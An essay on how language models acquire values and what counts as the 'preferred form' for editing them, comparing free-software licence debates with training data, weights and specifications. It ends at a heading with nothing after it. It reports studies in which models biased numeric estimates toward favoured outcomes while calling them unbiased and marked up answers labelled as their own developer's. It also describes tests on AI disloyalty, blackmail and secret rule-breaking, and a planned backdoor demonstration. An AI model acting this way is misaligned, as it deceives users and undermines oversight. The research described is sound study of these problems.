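# What Counts as the Preferred Form for Modifying an AI System's Values

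## How a language model gets its values and where they can be edited

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. During that training, an assistant acquires values, which here means only stable tendencies in what it recommends, refuses, ranks and does across many situations. Most people who depend on these tendencies had no part in forming them. For example, a firm may build a product on someone else's model, or a university may run a copy on its own machines. When someone there wants to change one of the model's values, they have to decide which file to edit.

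To change ordinary software, a programmer edits the source code, which free-software licences define as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it. A language model has no file that so clearly fills this role. Its developer holds training data, perhaps a second model that scores answers, often a written statement of how the model should behave, and the many gigabytes of numbers that make up the model itself. Changing any of these can change the model's values, but they differ greatly in how much they cost to change, how predictable the result is, and who has a copy.

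Suppose an agricultural college has downloaded an AI assistant that its developer released for anyone to run. Students ask it how to house laying hens or cut the cost of a canteen menu. Its answers cover yield, price and disease competently but leave out what the animals go through. The college wants the assistant to give weight to animal suffering when it advises on food and farming, in long reports as well as chats, and to keep doing so after the college trains it on next year's syllabus. The college doesn't want the assistant to moralize in every recipe or get worse at arithmetic. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight animals deserve, so the college can't assume the developer made the choice it would have made.

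### From raw text to a working assistant

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system is made as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Few developers give figures for each stage, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a family of models whose development was led by the Allen Institute for AI.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect text, filter it and remove duplicates. An algorithm then runs the text through the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to improve the network's predictions. The Olmo team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Anyone who has the text can add, delete or rewrite documents,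 but the change takes effect only when someone trains the model again. For the larger Olmo model, with 32 billion weights, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. Repeating that to change a model's values about hens would cost more than any college will pay. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full 56 days of training at $2.75 million, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions.

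Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, selected body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens in about a day and a half, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports hundreds of billions for frontier coding models. In both cases the text was meant to improve skills such as coding. Developers could equally use documents written to convey a value, such as farm-management manuals that count animal suffering as a cost alongside feed and vets' bills. Midtraining also produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which another team can train further without repeating the pretraining.

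Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. The examples are conversations with the answers written out, and the model learns to produce similar answers. This is the first stage where a reader can look up what the developer thought a good answer was. The college could search the file for poultry, rewrite the answers it finds, and retrain from the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning.

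After imitation, the model is trained on judgements made by people, or by another model, comparing several answers to the same question. In the classic arrangement, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. A developer can edit the judgements or the reward model. Other methods don't need a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and in mathematics or coding an automatic check of the result can supply the reward. No automatic check can tell whether advice on a broiler shed gave enough weight to the birds' welfare. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a family of models from Swiss public institutions that used both methods. They published the pairs and the annotated answers behind them, but their list of released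 models contains no reward model for a recipient to edit.

These later stages often rely on a written specification of how the model should behave and why. People or models consult it when they write examples and judge answers. The Apertus team calls its document a charter and gave only the smaller of its two models a final round of training on it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". Editing such a document does not change a model until somebody trains on the new wording. Even then, the model may depart from it, because training cannot cover every case and the model may generalize in unintended ways from the cases it does cover.

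All this work produces the finished weights. Anyone who has them can train the model further on their own examples, which takes far less computing than pretraining. All the Olmo post-training, from fine-tuning through reinforcement learning, took about nine days, and a small edit takes much less. They can also change some of the weights directly, but they cannot tell what the model values by reading the file.

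There are two more ways to intervene once the model is in use. Whoever deploys it can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. The college could write a paragraph about hens in ten minutes. How much such instructions can change depends on earlier training. In March 2026, OpenAI distinguished hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The second way is to change the running network's activations, the long list of numbers each layer passes to the next. An operator can push behaviour in some direction by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of the same length, to the activations. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

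### What counts as a value, and how researchers measure one

Saying that a model has values makes no claim about whether it has inner experience. Researchers define these values differently. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) counts preferences as values if they reflect some general, non-arbitrary principle, without assuming that a model acts on them in every context. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines values as a latent, stable structure of preference that shows in a model's judgements across diverse contexts. Under this stricter definition, a concern for hens that a model shows when writing essays but not when working on spreadsheets would not count as a value. For someone who wants to change a model, it seems better to treat stability as a matter of degree and measure it.

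Early studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, such as the World Values Survey. The forced choice has since become the commonest alternative. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, among them receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed models two at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, so that every pair yielded a probability. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

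P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should pick the better one about 92% of the time. The closer the fit, the more the choices look like the product of a single ranking. By varying quantities the same method yields exchange rates, such as how many hens' lives count for as much as one pig's.

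A second approach lets the model write freely and has a judge, usually another model, rate or classify the answer. This is closer to ordinary use, but it requires trusting the judge. Mazeika and colleagues tried a simple version, asking, for instance, which painting a model would save from a burning museum. They found that in more than 60% of cases, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest.

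The third approach is to observe how a model behaves while doing a task. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade a file of text answers. One model had written all of them, but the file credited them to different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an Anthropic model's than to those labelled as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the marks, and a questionnaire would be unlikely to have revealed this effect.

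### Whether the values hold still

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have already emerged in language models. Across 23 models, the larger ones had more orderly preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The researchers could also predict the utilities fitted to these preferences from the models' activations, which suggests that the ranking is not just an artifact of the statistical method. Some of the preferences were unwelcome. For example, the utilities implied that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

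That last result did not hold when the question changed slightly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same set of countries. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair. Forced choices are meant to expose leanings too slight to show otherwise, but real requests seldom forbid an even-handed answer, and a leaning that disappears whenever a neutral answer is allowed hardly counts as a value. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) also reports cyclic preferences between broad values in nearly all the models it tested on moral dilemmas.

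The task in which a question is asked affects a model's answer more than the question's wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models forced choices, both as bare questions and as steps in writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On one model, rewording the questions produced a significant shift in 10% of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37%. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the ranking stayed broadly the same across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

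The results for animals are unusual, and they bear directly on the college's hens. Outcomes such as saving a hundred dogs or a hundred bees moved up and down the ranking more than those in any other category. But their value relative to a fixed sum of money moved less than that of any other category, by a factor of 1.58 or 1.87 depending on the sum. A model may therefore value animals overall fairly consistently while changing how it ranks different animals against each other.

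Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the coherence of models' preferences in another way. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest in the feature that made it good or bad. They compared every version with the same 30 statements. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met that standard, and the best model reached 80.1%. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence, and by a more lenient measure of fit most sequences did rise. Life and species was the most coherent category, and religion and personal freedom were among the least coherent.

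A model's stable ranking of outcomes may not affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) recovered rankings from seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to try hard produced work that won 76.8% of its comparisons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when questioned than when they played strategic games.

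Betley and colleagues, by contrast, found that values did shape models' work. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards the donation. Claude models often revised a figure until it landed on the good side, while describing it as unbiased in their visible reasoning. The difference from Zhou and Ackerman's null result may be due to the task. A model can nudge a number towards a favoured outcome, but writing a better essay takes a general effort that the promise of a reward apparently does not produce. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that measured preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The college wants to change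 advice, so the evidence is more favourable to its project than the null result suggests.

The sceptics have shown that the rough ranking of a model's values is much more stable than the numbers assigned to them, and that any measurement is specific to the setting that produced it. I don't think they have shown that models lack values.

If they are right, the model's concern for animals may be a family of tendencies, one for menus, one for essays and one for spreadsheets, rather than a single quantity, and an edit would have to move them together. The college would need to list the settings it cares about and test the model in each, before and after the edit. It would also need to know how much the answers already vary between settings, because an edit that raised the weight on animals by half in one kind of task would fall within the range that changing the task already produces. A form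 of the model that works in only one setting, such as a system prompt for a menu planner, might be enough for someone who cares only about that setting.

The dispute also affects how early in training an edit has to start. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that preferences come from pretraining data, because large models from different developers have similar ones, and Trhlik and colleagues trace the effects of context to the same source. But Ajayi and colleagues found that the base version of GLM-4.5 kept the right order in 10.1% of sequences, while the version with post-training did so in 79.5%. They scored the base version by a different method, which may explain part of the gap, but later training seems at least to put preferences in order. If so, someone who has only the finished weights has more scope to edit the model's values than they would if those values came from pretraining alone.

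### Who can touch what

What a person can edit depends first on what the developer has released. Xu and colleagues say a fully open release should contain weights, data, code, recipes and values, by which they mean the published principles that guide the model's behaviour. They note that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights alone. Olmo 3 and the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) are exceptions, with data and checkpoints for each major stage. Many of the most capable models are available only through an API, which lets customers send text and receive answers while the developer keeps the weights. An outside auditor usually wants to examine a model without changing it, and sees only what the developer agrees to show.

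| Who | What they have | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, specification, any reward model, checkpoints, weights, the running system | Everything, at any stage |
| Holder of a fully open release | Weights, training data, code, stage checkpoints, sometimes a charter | Everything released; in practice the later stages, because pretraining costs too much |
| Holder of open weights | Finished weights, sometimes the base model | Weights, system prompt and activations, using their own data |
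| API customer | Answers to the text they send | System prompt; weights only indirectly, where the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer grants, from answers alone to weights and documents | Usually nothing in the released model |

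## What "preferred form for modification" means for software and for trained models

A college that has downloaded a model's weights can run its assistant, just as anyone can run a program they have only in compiled form. In the 1980s, free-software developers decided that being able to run a program was not enough, and they wrote into their licences what else recipients should get. Arguments about what a language model's developer should hand over now start from that rule.

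### The rule for software

The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone copy, change and distribute a program, provided they give the next recipient the same freedoms. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as any other form. Anyone who distributes object code must also supply the source, including the scripts that control building and installation. They can leave out standard tools, such as compilers, and anything the recipient could regenerate automatically from the rest of the source.

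Point 2 of the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) similarly requires the source in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This excludes deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms such as a preprocessor's output. The OSI reasons that programs can't evolve unless people modify them, so modification has to be easy.

The GNU Project's introductory page *What is free software?* shows why a compiled program fails this test. It prints a short function, `distance`, which subtracts the coordinates of two points and takes the square root of the summed squares. It also prints a program in executable form, which starts 1314258944, -232267772, -231844864. A programmer could extend `distance` to three dimensions by adding a line for the third coordinate and another term to the sum. To make that change in an executable, they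 would have to work out which numbers encode the addition, insert new ones, and correct any addresses that shifted as a result.

In *What is source code?*, Francesco Poli points out that a hex editor, a tool for altering raw bytes, can make any modification to any file. If source meant any form that someone could reasonably modify, everything would be source, so the definition specifies the "preferred" form. Poli argues that the preference that counts is that of the person who last modified the work, because what they did is better evidence than what anyone claims they would do. The GNU Project's free-software definition, *What is Free Software?*, likewise treats whatever form a developer changes as the source of that developer's version. A binary can count as source only if its developer always maintains it by patching the binary and has no other source. This exception leaves open the possibility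 that a file of model weights is source.

One purpose of the rule is to make recipients as able to modify a program as its author is. If the maker of a consumer device can install modified software on it but buyers can't, version 3 of the GPL requires the maker to give them the information they need to do so. But people who use a program over a network receive no copy, so the GPL doesn't entitle them to the source. Customers who use a model through an API would be in the same position even if the GPL covered the model.

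The preferred form is also meant to let the recipient read what the author made. The GNU Project groups the freedom to study a program with the freedom to change it, and makes access to the source code a precondition for both. For ordinary programs, nobody had to choose between a form for reading and a form for editing, because programmers read the same file they edit.

### What the licensing bodies want from model developers

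In October 2024, the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved an Open Source AI Definition. More than 100 people from 27 countries had worked on it, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). A developer who wants the label must release the model's parameters (its weights), the code that built the dataset and trained the model, and the training data. For data they can't distribute, they can instead publish "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

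The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues against treating training data as source code. People can read the Linux kernel's human-written source code and rebuild the kernel from it, but a language model acquires its abilities during training, in ways that even its creators often can't predict and struggle to repeat. The OSI adds that the volunteer groups it consulted thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did. It also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because hospitals can't publish their patients' records and copyright law differs from country to country.

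The legal reasons may justify accepting an incomplete release, but they don't affect which form a developer would choose to edit. The OSI's position is also less clear than its denial suggests, because it lists "all legally shareable data" as one of four parts of the preferred form. The same records could then belong to the preferred form in one country but not in another.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, starts from the same premise but asks for more. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a February 2025 talk, Kooyman and Siewicz said that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code, but that training data should still be free and users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. They argued that users should have all they need to control the computing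 they do with the model, whether or not the data is called source code.

In a statement that FOSS Force quotes, the FSF declined to call an application free unless its training data is also free. It accepted that some developers have valid moral reasons to withhold data, such as patients' privacy. Their applications would be nonfree, but using them could be ethically excusable. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a defender of the OSI took this to mean that the two organizations hold very similar positions. They agree about the word "source" but disagree about what a recipient should receive.

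Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had a practical reason to decide which models count as free, because it admits only free software to the main section of its archive. The OSI derived its Open Source Definition from Debian's guidelines. In April 2025, Mo Zhou proposed that a model without its original training data or training program should not count as free. Eight other developers seconded the proposal, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

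Zhou's rationale, on Debian's website, compares training with compiling the text editor Emacs. A compiler turns the file `emacs.c` into the Emacs executable, and training software turns training data into a model, so the data corresponds to `emacs.c`. Zhou accepted that people can fine-tune a model without the data, but listed changes that require more than the model, such as replacing the tokenizer (the part that splits text into units) to support a new language, or altering the network's architecture. Zhou also argued that if a model discriminated against a group of people, only its original author could repair it at a fundamental level. An appendix on Debian's site acknowledges that, under the proposal, almost no useful existing model could enter the main section.

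In *Proposal Alternative* (2025), Sam Hartman disagreed about what people would do. He argued that training costs so much that the model itself is often the preferred form, and that people who had the original data would not choose to start from it. He compared full fine-tuning to working in Smalltalk, a system in which programmers alter a live environment and save the result, and lighter fine-tuning, which stores its changes separately, to the patch files that Debian's guidelines already allow. Under his proposal, the original data would qualify, and so would a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning. A model with tools for further training would sometimes qualify, if its own developers modified it that way. However, nothing could be the preferred form if the upstream developers kept a more preferred one private.

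A developer who publishes weights but revises a private file of examples for each new version would fail that condition, while a volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's weights and publishes the examples would pass. Aigars Mahinovs drafted a further option, *Training data is not source code* (2025), which used the OSI's notion of data information. One person who replied on the mailing list thought it dealt better with models whose data nobody can distribute.

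Russ Allbery (2025) made the fullest argument on the other side in his reply to *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. Allbery thinks source should be auditable as well as convenient to modify, and should show people or their tools how the author constructed the software. He agreed that weights are enough for some modifications but was not convinced that they are enough for all, and he said nobody can analyse them to learn what choices were made in labelling the data. His main example was a company that makes its model describe its own products favourably. Someone with the training data could hope to find the material responsible and, at least for a smaller model, rebuild without it. Otherwise they would have to reverse-engineer the model, which is much harder.

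Allbery would insist on the data even if upstream had deleted it, because he thinks source should mean more than having the same materials as upstream. Poli's essay, which does not discuss language models, suggests the opposite, because nobody can prefer a form that no longer exists. The two writers want source for different purposes. If source is only meant to let people make changes, deleting the data doesn't put recipients at a disadvantage to the author, who has lost it too. But if source is also meant to let people find out what is in the software, recipients lose just as much whether or not the author still has the data.

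Neither Debian proposal reached a vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou wrote that the community was underprepared and promised a demonstration before the next attempt. He planned to plant a backdoor in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and ask those who regard weights as the preferred form to remove it by editing the matrices. Hartman then withdrew his proposal on 8 May in *Withdrawing my option* (2025). It had never had enough seconders.

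Users of the OSI's forum discussed the same question in *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*. One of them reported a straw poll in which 87% of 15 voters chose data over the model as the form in which a practitioner would modify a model. With so few votes, the poll illustrates opinion in that thread but is weak evidence of what practitioners do. A more useful argument in the thread is that builders repeatedly filter, deduplicate and normalise their data while developing a model, and compare the models that result. Under the GNU Project's rule, a form that developers keep changing has a good claim to be source.

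The question was still open in late 2026. The OSI's definition remained at version 1.0 in August. In April, the FSF listed what users need to control machine learning, including complete training inputs, configuration settings, the trained model and the source code, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. But in May the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page still described the FSF as working on the subject. Debian's August vote on language models, recorded in its *General Resolution* (2026), concerned contributors' use of AI tools. The winning statement neither endorses nor prohibits such use, and it does not define what counts as a model's source.

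### Training compared with compiling

Zhou's comparison is right that developers start with data and end with a model, but it is less accurate about what a recipient could do with the data.

A laptop can compile Emacs in minutes, so for most purposes having the source is enough to be able to use it. Retraining a model such as Olmo 3 is far beyond a college's budget. Zhou notes that individuals could write a program such as Emacs on their own when the free-software movement began, whereas today's free-software communities can't easily train a large model. A college that received every document behind its assistant would have the developer's starting materials but couldn't use them as the developer did.

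Compiling is also repeatable. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that the GPL always relied on a dependable route from source to object code, and that machine learning breaks it. A model's weights depend on the data and code, but also on the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Hatta regards exact repetition as a hard but solvable engineering problem, and researchers have solved it for some models. Still, a recipient who has every published ingredient of a large model can't count on getting the same weights.

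Software developers have also had to work to get identical bytes from the same source code, through a practice called reproducible builds. But a programmer who changes one line of Emacs rarely needs identical bytes, because the rest of the program will behave as before. Someone editing a model's values can't assume the rest of the model will. If retraining on unchanged data would shift the assistant's advice on hens a little, the college can't attribute a small shift to its edit.

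The most fundamental difference between source code and training data is that no rules specify what each training document does to the model. A programming language has rules for what each statement does, and a compiler that breaks them has a bug. A manual on broiler sheds does not state how an assistant should answer a question about them, and its effect depends on what the network generalises from it and from the rest of the training data. Someone could read the whole training set and still guess wrongly about the model's values. This weakens the case for calling training data the model's source, though it doesn't defeat Allbery's point, because searching for a planted advertisement is easier than predicting a tendency that nobody planted.

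A developer can also train finished weights on new examples to get modified weights, but can't compile the Emacs executable with ten new lines of C to get an improved Emacs. Hartman's comparison with Smalltalk fits this better than Zhou's with `emacs.c`. This difference also explains why the OSI includes the weights in the preferred form even though they are the product of training. Programmers don't normally count an executable as part of its own source, and the GPL lets distributors omit whatever recipients can regenerate automatically. Weights would fall under that exemption if training were cheap and repeatable.

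A contributor to another OSI forum thread, *Training data access*, rejects the comparison between models and binaries because a model's mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But a compiled program's instructions are also exactly defined, in the processor's manual. People still want the source code because knowing what each instruction does doesn't tell them what the program will do or where to change it.

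### Whether the preferred form depends on the change

The GPL's definition refers to "modifications" without distinguishing between kinds. For most programs the distinction doesn't matter, because a programmer would edit the same source code to correct a spelling mistake or add a feature. For a trained model, the preferred form depends on the modification. Someone replacing the tokenizer may need the original data, while someone who wants replies in a house style may need only the weights and a few hundred examples.

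Poli, writing about digital photographs, says that a photographer would need the people and things in front of the camera to re-create a picture from scratch, but that the preferred form for modifying it is the image file. By the same reasoning, pretraining text resembles the scene and weights resemble the picture. The analogy supports Hartman up to a point. However, a retoucher can see the picture, whereas nobody can look at the weights and see a value. Developers also repeatedly change the pretraining text and train again, while most photographers don't restage and retake their pictures.

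Adding a skill and changing a value may also call for different forms. Suppose the college wants its assistant to calculate feed rations. It can write worked examples, train the assistant on them and check the sums. The skill only needs to appear when someone asks about rations. A concern for animal suffering should appear in requests that nobody listed, such as a catering budget or a question about rats in a grain store, but not in a request for a bread recipe. The edit also has to overcome the assistant's existing habit of leaving animals out of its answers. A set of examples large enough to teach the skill may therefore teach the concern poorly. Experiments are needed to find out how far fine-tuning can go.

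Developers' own practice gives some indication of the preferred form. To revise how an assistant behaves, they usually rewrite the specification, the examples or the judgements and rerun the later stages of training, without repeating pretraining. Sean Grove of OpenAI has even argued that the specification is the real source. If Hartman's condition applied to values in particular, a developer that released the weights but not these materials would be withholding the more preferred form. The same release might be adequate for someone who wanted to add a skill.

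### Six tests for an editable form

For ordinary software, the form that developers choose to edit is also readable, takes little computing to rebuild, and can be shown to correspond to the program that runs. For a trained model, each of these properties may belong to a different file, or to none. It is therefore more useful to ask about each property separately than to look for a single file to call the source. The six tests below are based on the licences' aims and on how training differs from compiling, but they are this reference's own, and no licensing body has adopted them.

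| Test | Question | What the college would check |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Does the edit carry over to cases nobody wrote down? | Advice on farmed fish, after an edit that mentioned only hens and pigs |
| Containment | Does it leave everything else alone? | Arithmetic, disease advice and bread recipes |
| Persistence | Does it survive later training and long use? | The same questions after next year's syllabus, and late in a long conversation |
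| Legibility | Can a reader predict behaviour from the form? | Whether a colleague who has read only the edited form can foresee the answers |
| Correspondence | Can someone show that the running system came from this form? | Whether the published documents really produced the downloaded weights |
| Parity | Is the third party as well placed as upstream? | Whether the developer could make the same edit better with something it has kept |

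Programmers seldom need names for reach, containment and persistence, because a changed line of code applies to every input that reaches it and stays changed until somebody edits it again. Changes can cause bugs elsewhere, but a programmer can trace which parts of the program depend on the line. Nobody can yet trace the effects of a training example as confidently, so the college would have to measure them.

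Reach and containment also conflict, and no measurement can settle where the boundary lies. If the assistant starts to mention how long a rat takes to die in a trap, one lecturer may welcome the edit's reach and another may complain that it now affects advice on pest control. The college has to decide which cases the value covers before it tests anything. Persistence has a drawback too, because an edit that no later training could undo would suit the college but leave the next recipient, who may value animal welfare differently, less free to change the model than the college was.

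Legibility and correspondence both matter to someone who wants to study a program, but a form can have one without the other. A clear statement of principles is legible, but without evidence that the developer trained the model on it, a reader has to take the developer's word that it was used. Weights correspond to the running system as closely as any form could, but nobody can read them. Hatta notes that someone who receives only the weights or only the data can't check whether the disclosed training procedure produced the model.

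Parity is the licences' original aim, but it needs a broader meaning here. The GPL secures access to the materials and leaves recipients to find the skill and time to use them. That is manageable when the materials are text files and the compiler is free. With a model, the developer and the college could hold identical copies of the training data and still lack parity, because only the developer can afford to train on it. Anyone judging parity therefore has to consider money, computing power and expertise as well as files, and record which are missing. They also have to judge parity separately from legibility, because a developer who has deleted the training data is as unable to search it as the college is, and neither can find out what it contained.

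## Training data

Zhou's proposal to Debian treated training data as a model's source code. If that is right, the college should be able to change its assistant's advice on hens by editing the text the assistant learned from. Several teams have tried such edits, one of which targeted animal welfare. Their results differ in how far the changes extended and how long they lasted.

### Making the edit

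Someone who wants to change one of a model's values through its training data has to find the relevant examples, change them, and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the originals. They then have to ask the old and new models the same questions.

The search is hard because probably no single document taught the assistant to leave animals out. It probably learned this from thousands of competent answers about feed, housing and budgets, whose writers had no reason to mention what the birds go through. A search for "poultry" would find some of these answers but miss other relevant documents, such as canteen menus.

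Deleting the examples that show an unwanted behaviour often does little to remove it. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The trained model tended to doubt that the year was really 2026 when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own data. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the doubt, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the model still learns the doubt from related behaviour in the remaining examples. If the college deleted every answer that ignored the welfare of hens, its model would still learn from the answers about pigs, feed prices and menus. Rewriting answers or adding documents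 gives the model something different to learn.

Retraining costs more the earlier the changed examples appear in training, because the editor also has to repeat every later stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for each of its models, which have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. Olmo 3's budget implies a price of roughly $2 per chip-hour. The table uses that price and, below the first row, assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

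| What the editor runs, for a model of about 7 billion weights | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 1,800 | $3,600 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a full set of conversations | 4 billion | 150 | $300 |
| A short extra round of document training | 1 billion | 36 | $70 |
| About 3,000 new documents | 5 million | under 1 | under $1 |

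These rough estimates cover only computing, not writing the documents, testing the result or paying someone who knows how to do both. Costs also rise steeply with size. Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million because it has nearly five times as many weights and learned from about ten times as many tokens. Still, the college could easily afford the options in the last three rows. The more important question is whether such a small edit changes what the assistant values.

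### Documents about good and bad AI systems

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about treacherous AI systems makes the model more treacherous. They trained four models from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a tempting choice. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

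The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The researchers generated documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
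|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits DeepMind's experience with deletion. The effect also persisted through later training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and were then tested with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when added late. A version trained on them only in a final extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the version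 trained on them throughout.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate the characters in their training data. The documents about good behaviour also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. In the version that used the documents throughout, scores on easy science questions and on everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points.

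In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents (around 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

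On Tice's questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three scored much higher than Tice's models had. The order disappeared in conversation. The copies trained on documents about good AI and bad AI scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests. The good-AI copy did better in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, and the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, with chances to cheat at impossible coding tasks or break rules in secret, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour of either sort may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

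The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Tice's late version used about 500 million synthetic tokens, not vastly more than OpenAI's 340 million, although OpenAI's model had presumably been trained on much more text beforehand. The later training differed more. Tice and colleagues used conversations and preference pairs, including some about safety, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In most of OpenAI's tests, that training affected behaviour more than the documents did. Tice's held-back test scenarios were new but still offered a choice of two actions, whereas OpenAI also tested free conversation and long tasks. Because OpenAI changed the model, the later training and the tests at once, its result doesn't show which mattered most.

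The studies agree on the direction of the effect when they use the same questions, so they disagree mainly about how far the effect extends. On that point, OpenAI's evidence is more relevant to the college, whose students want housing plans and menus rather than answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Documents about animals

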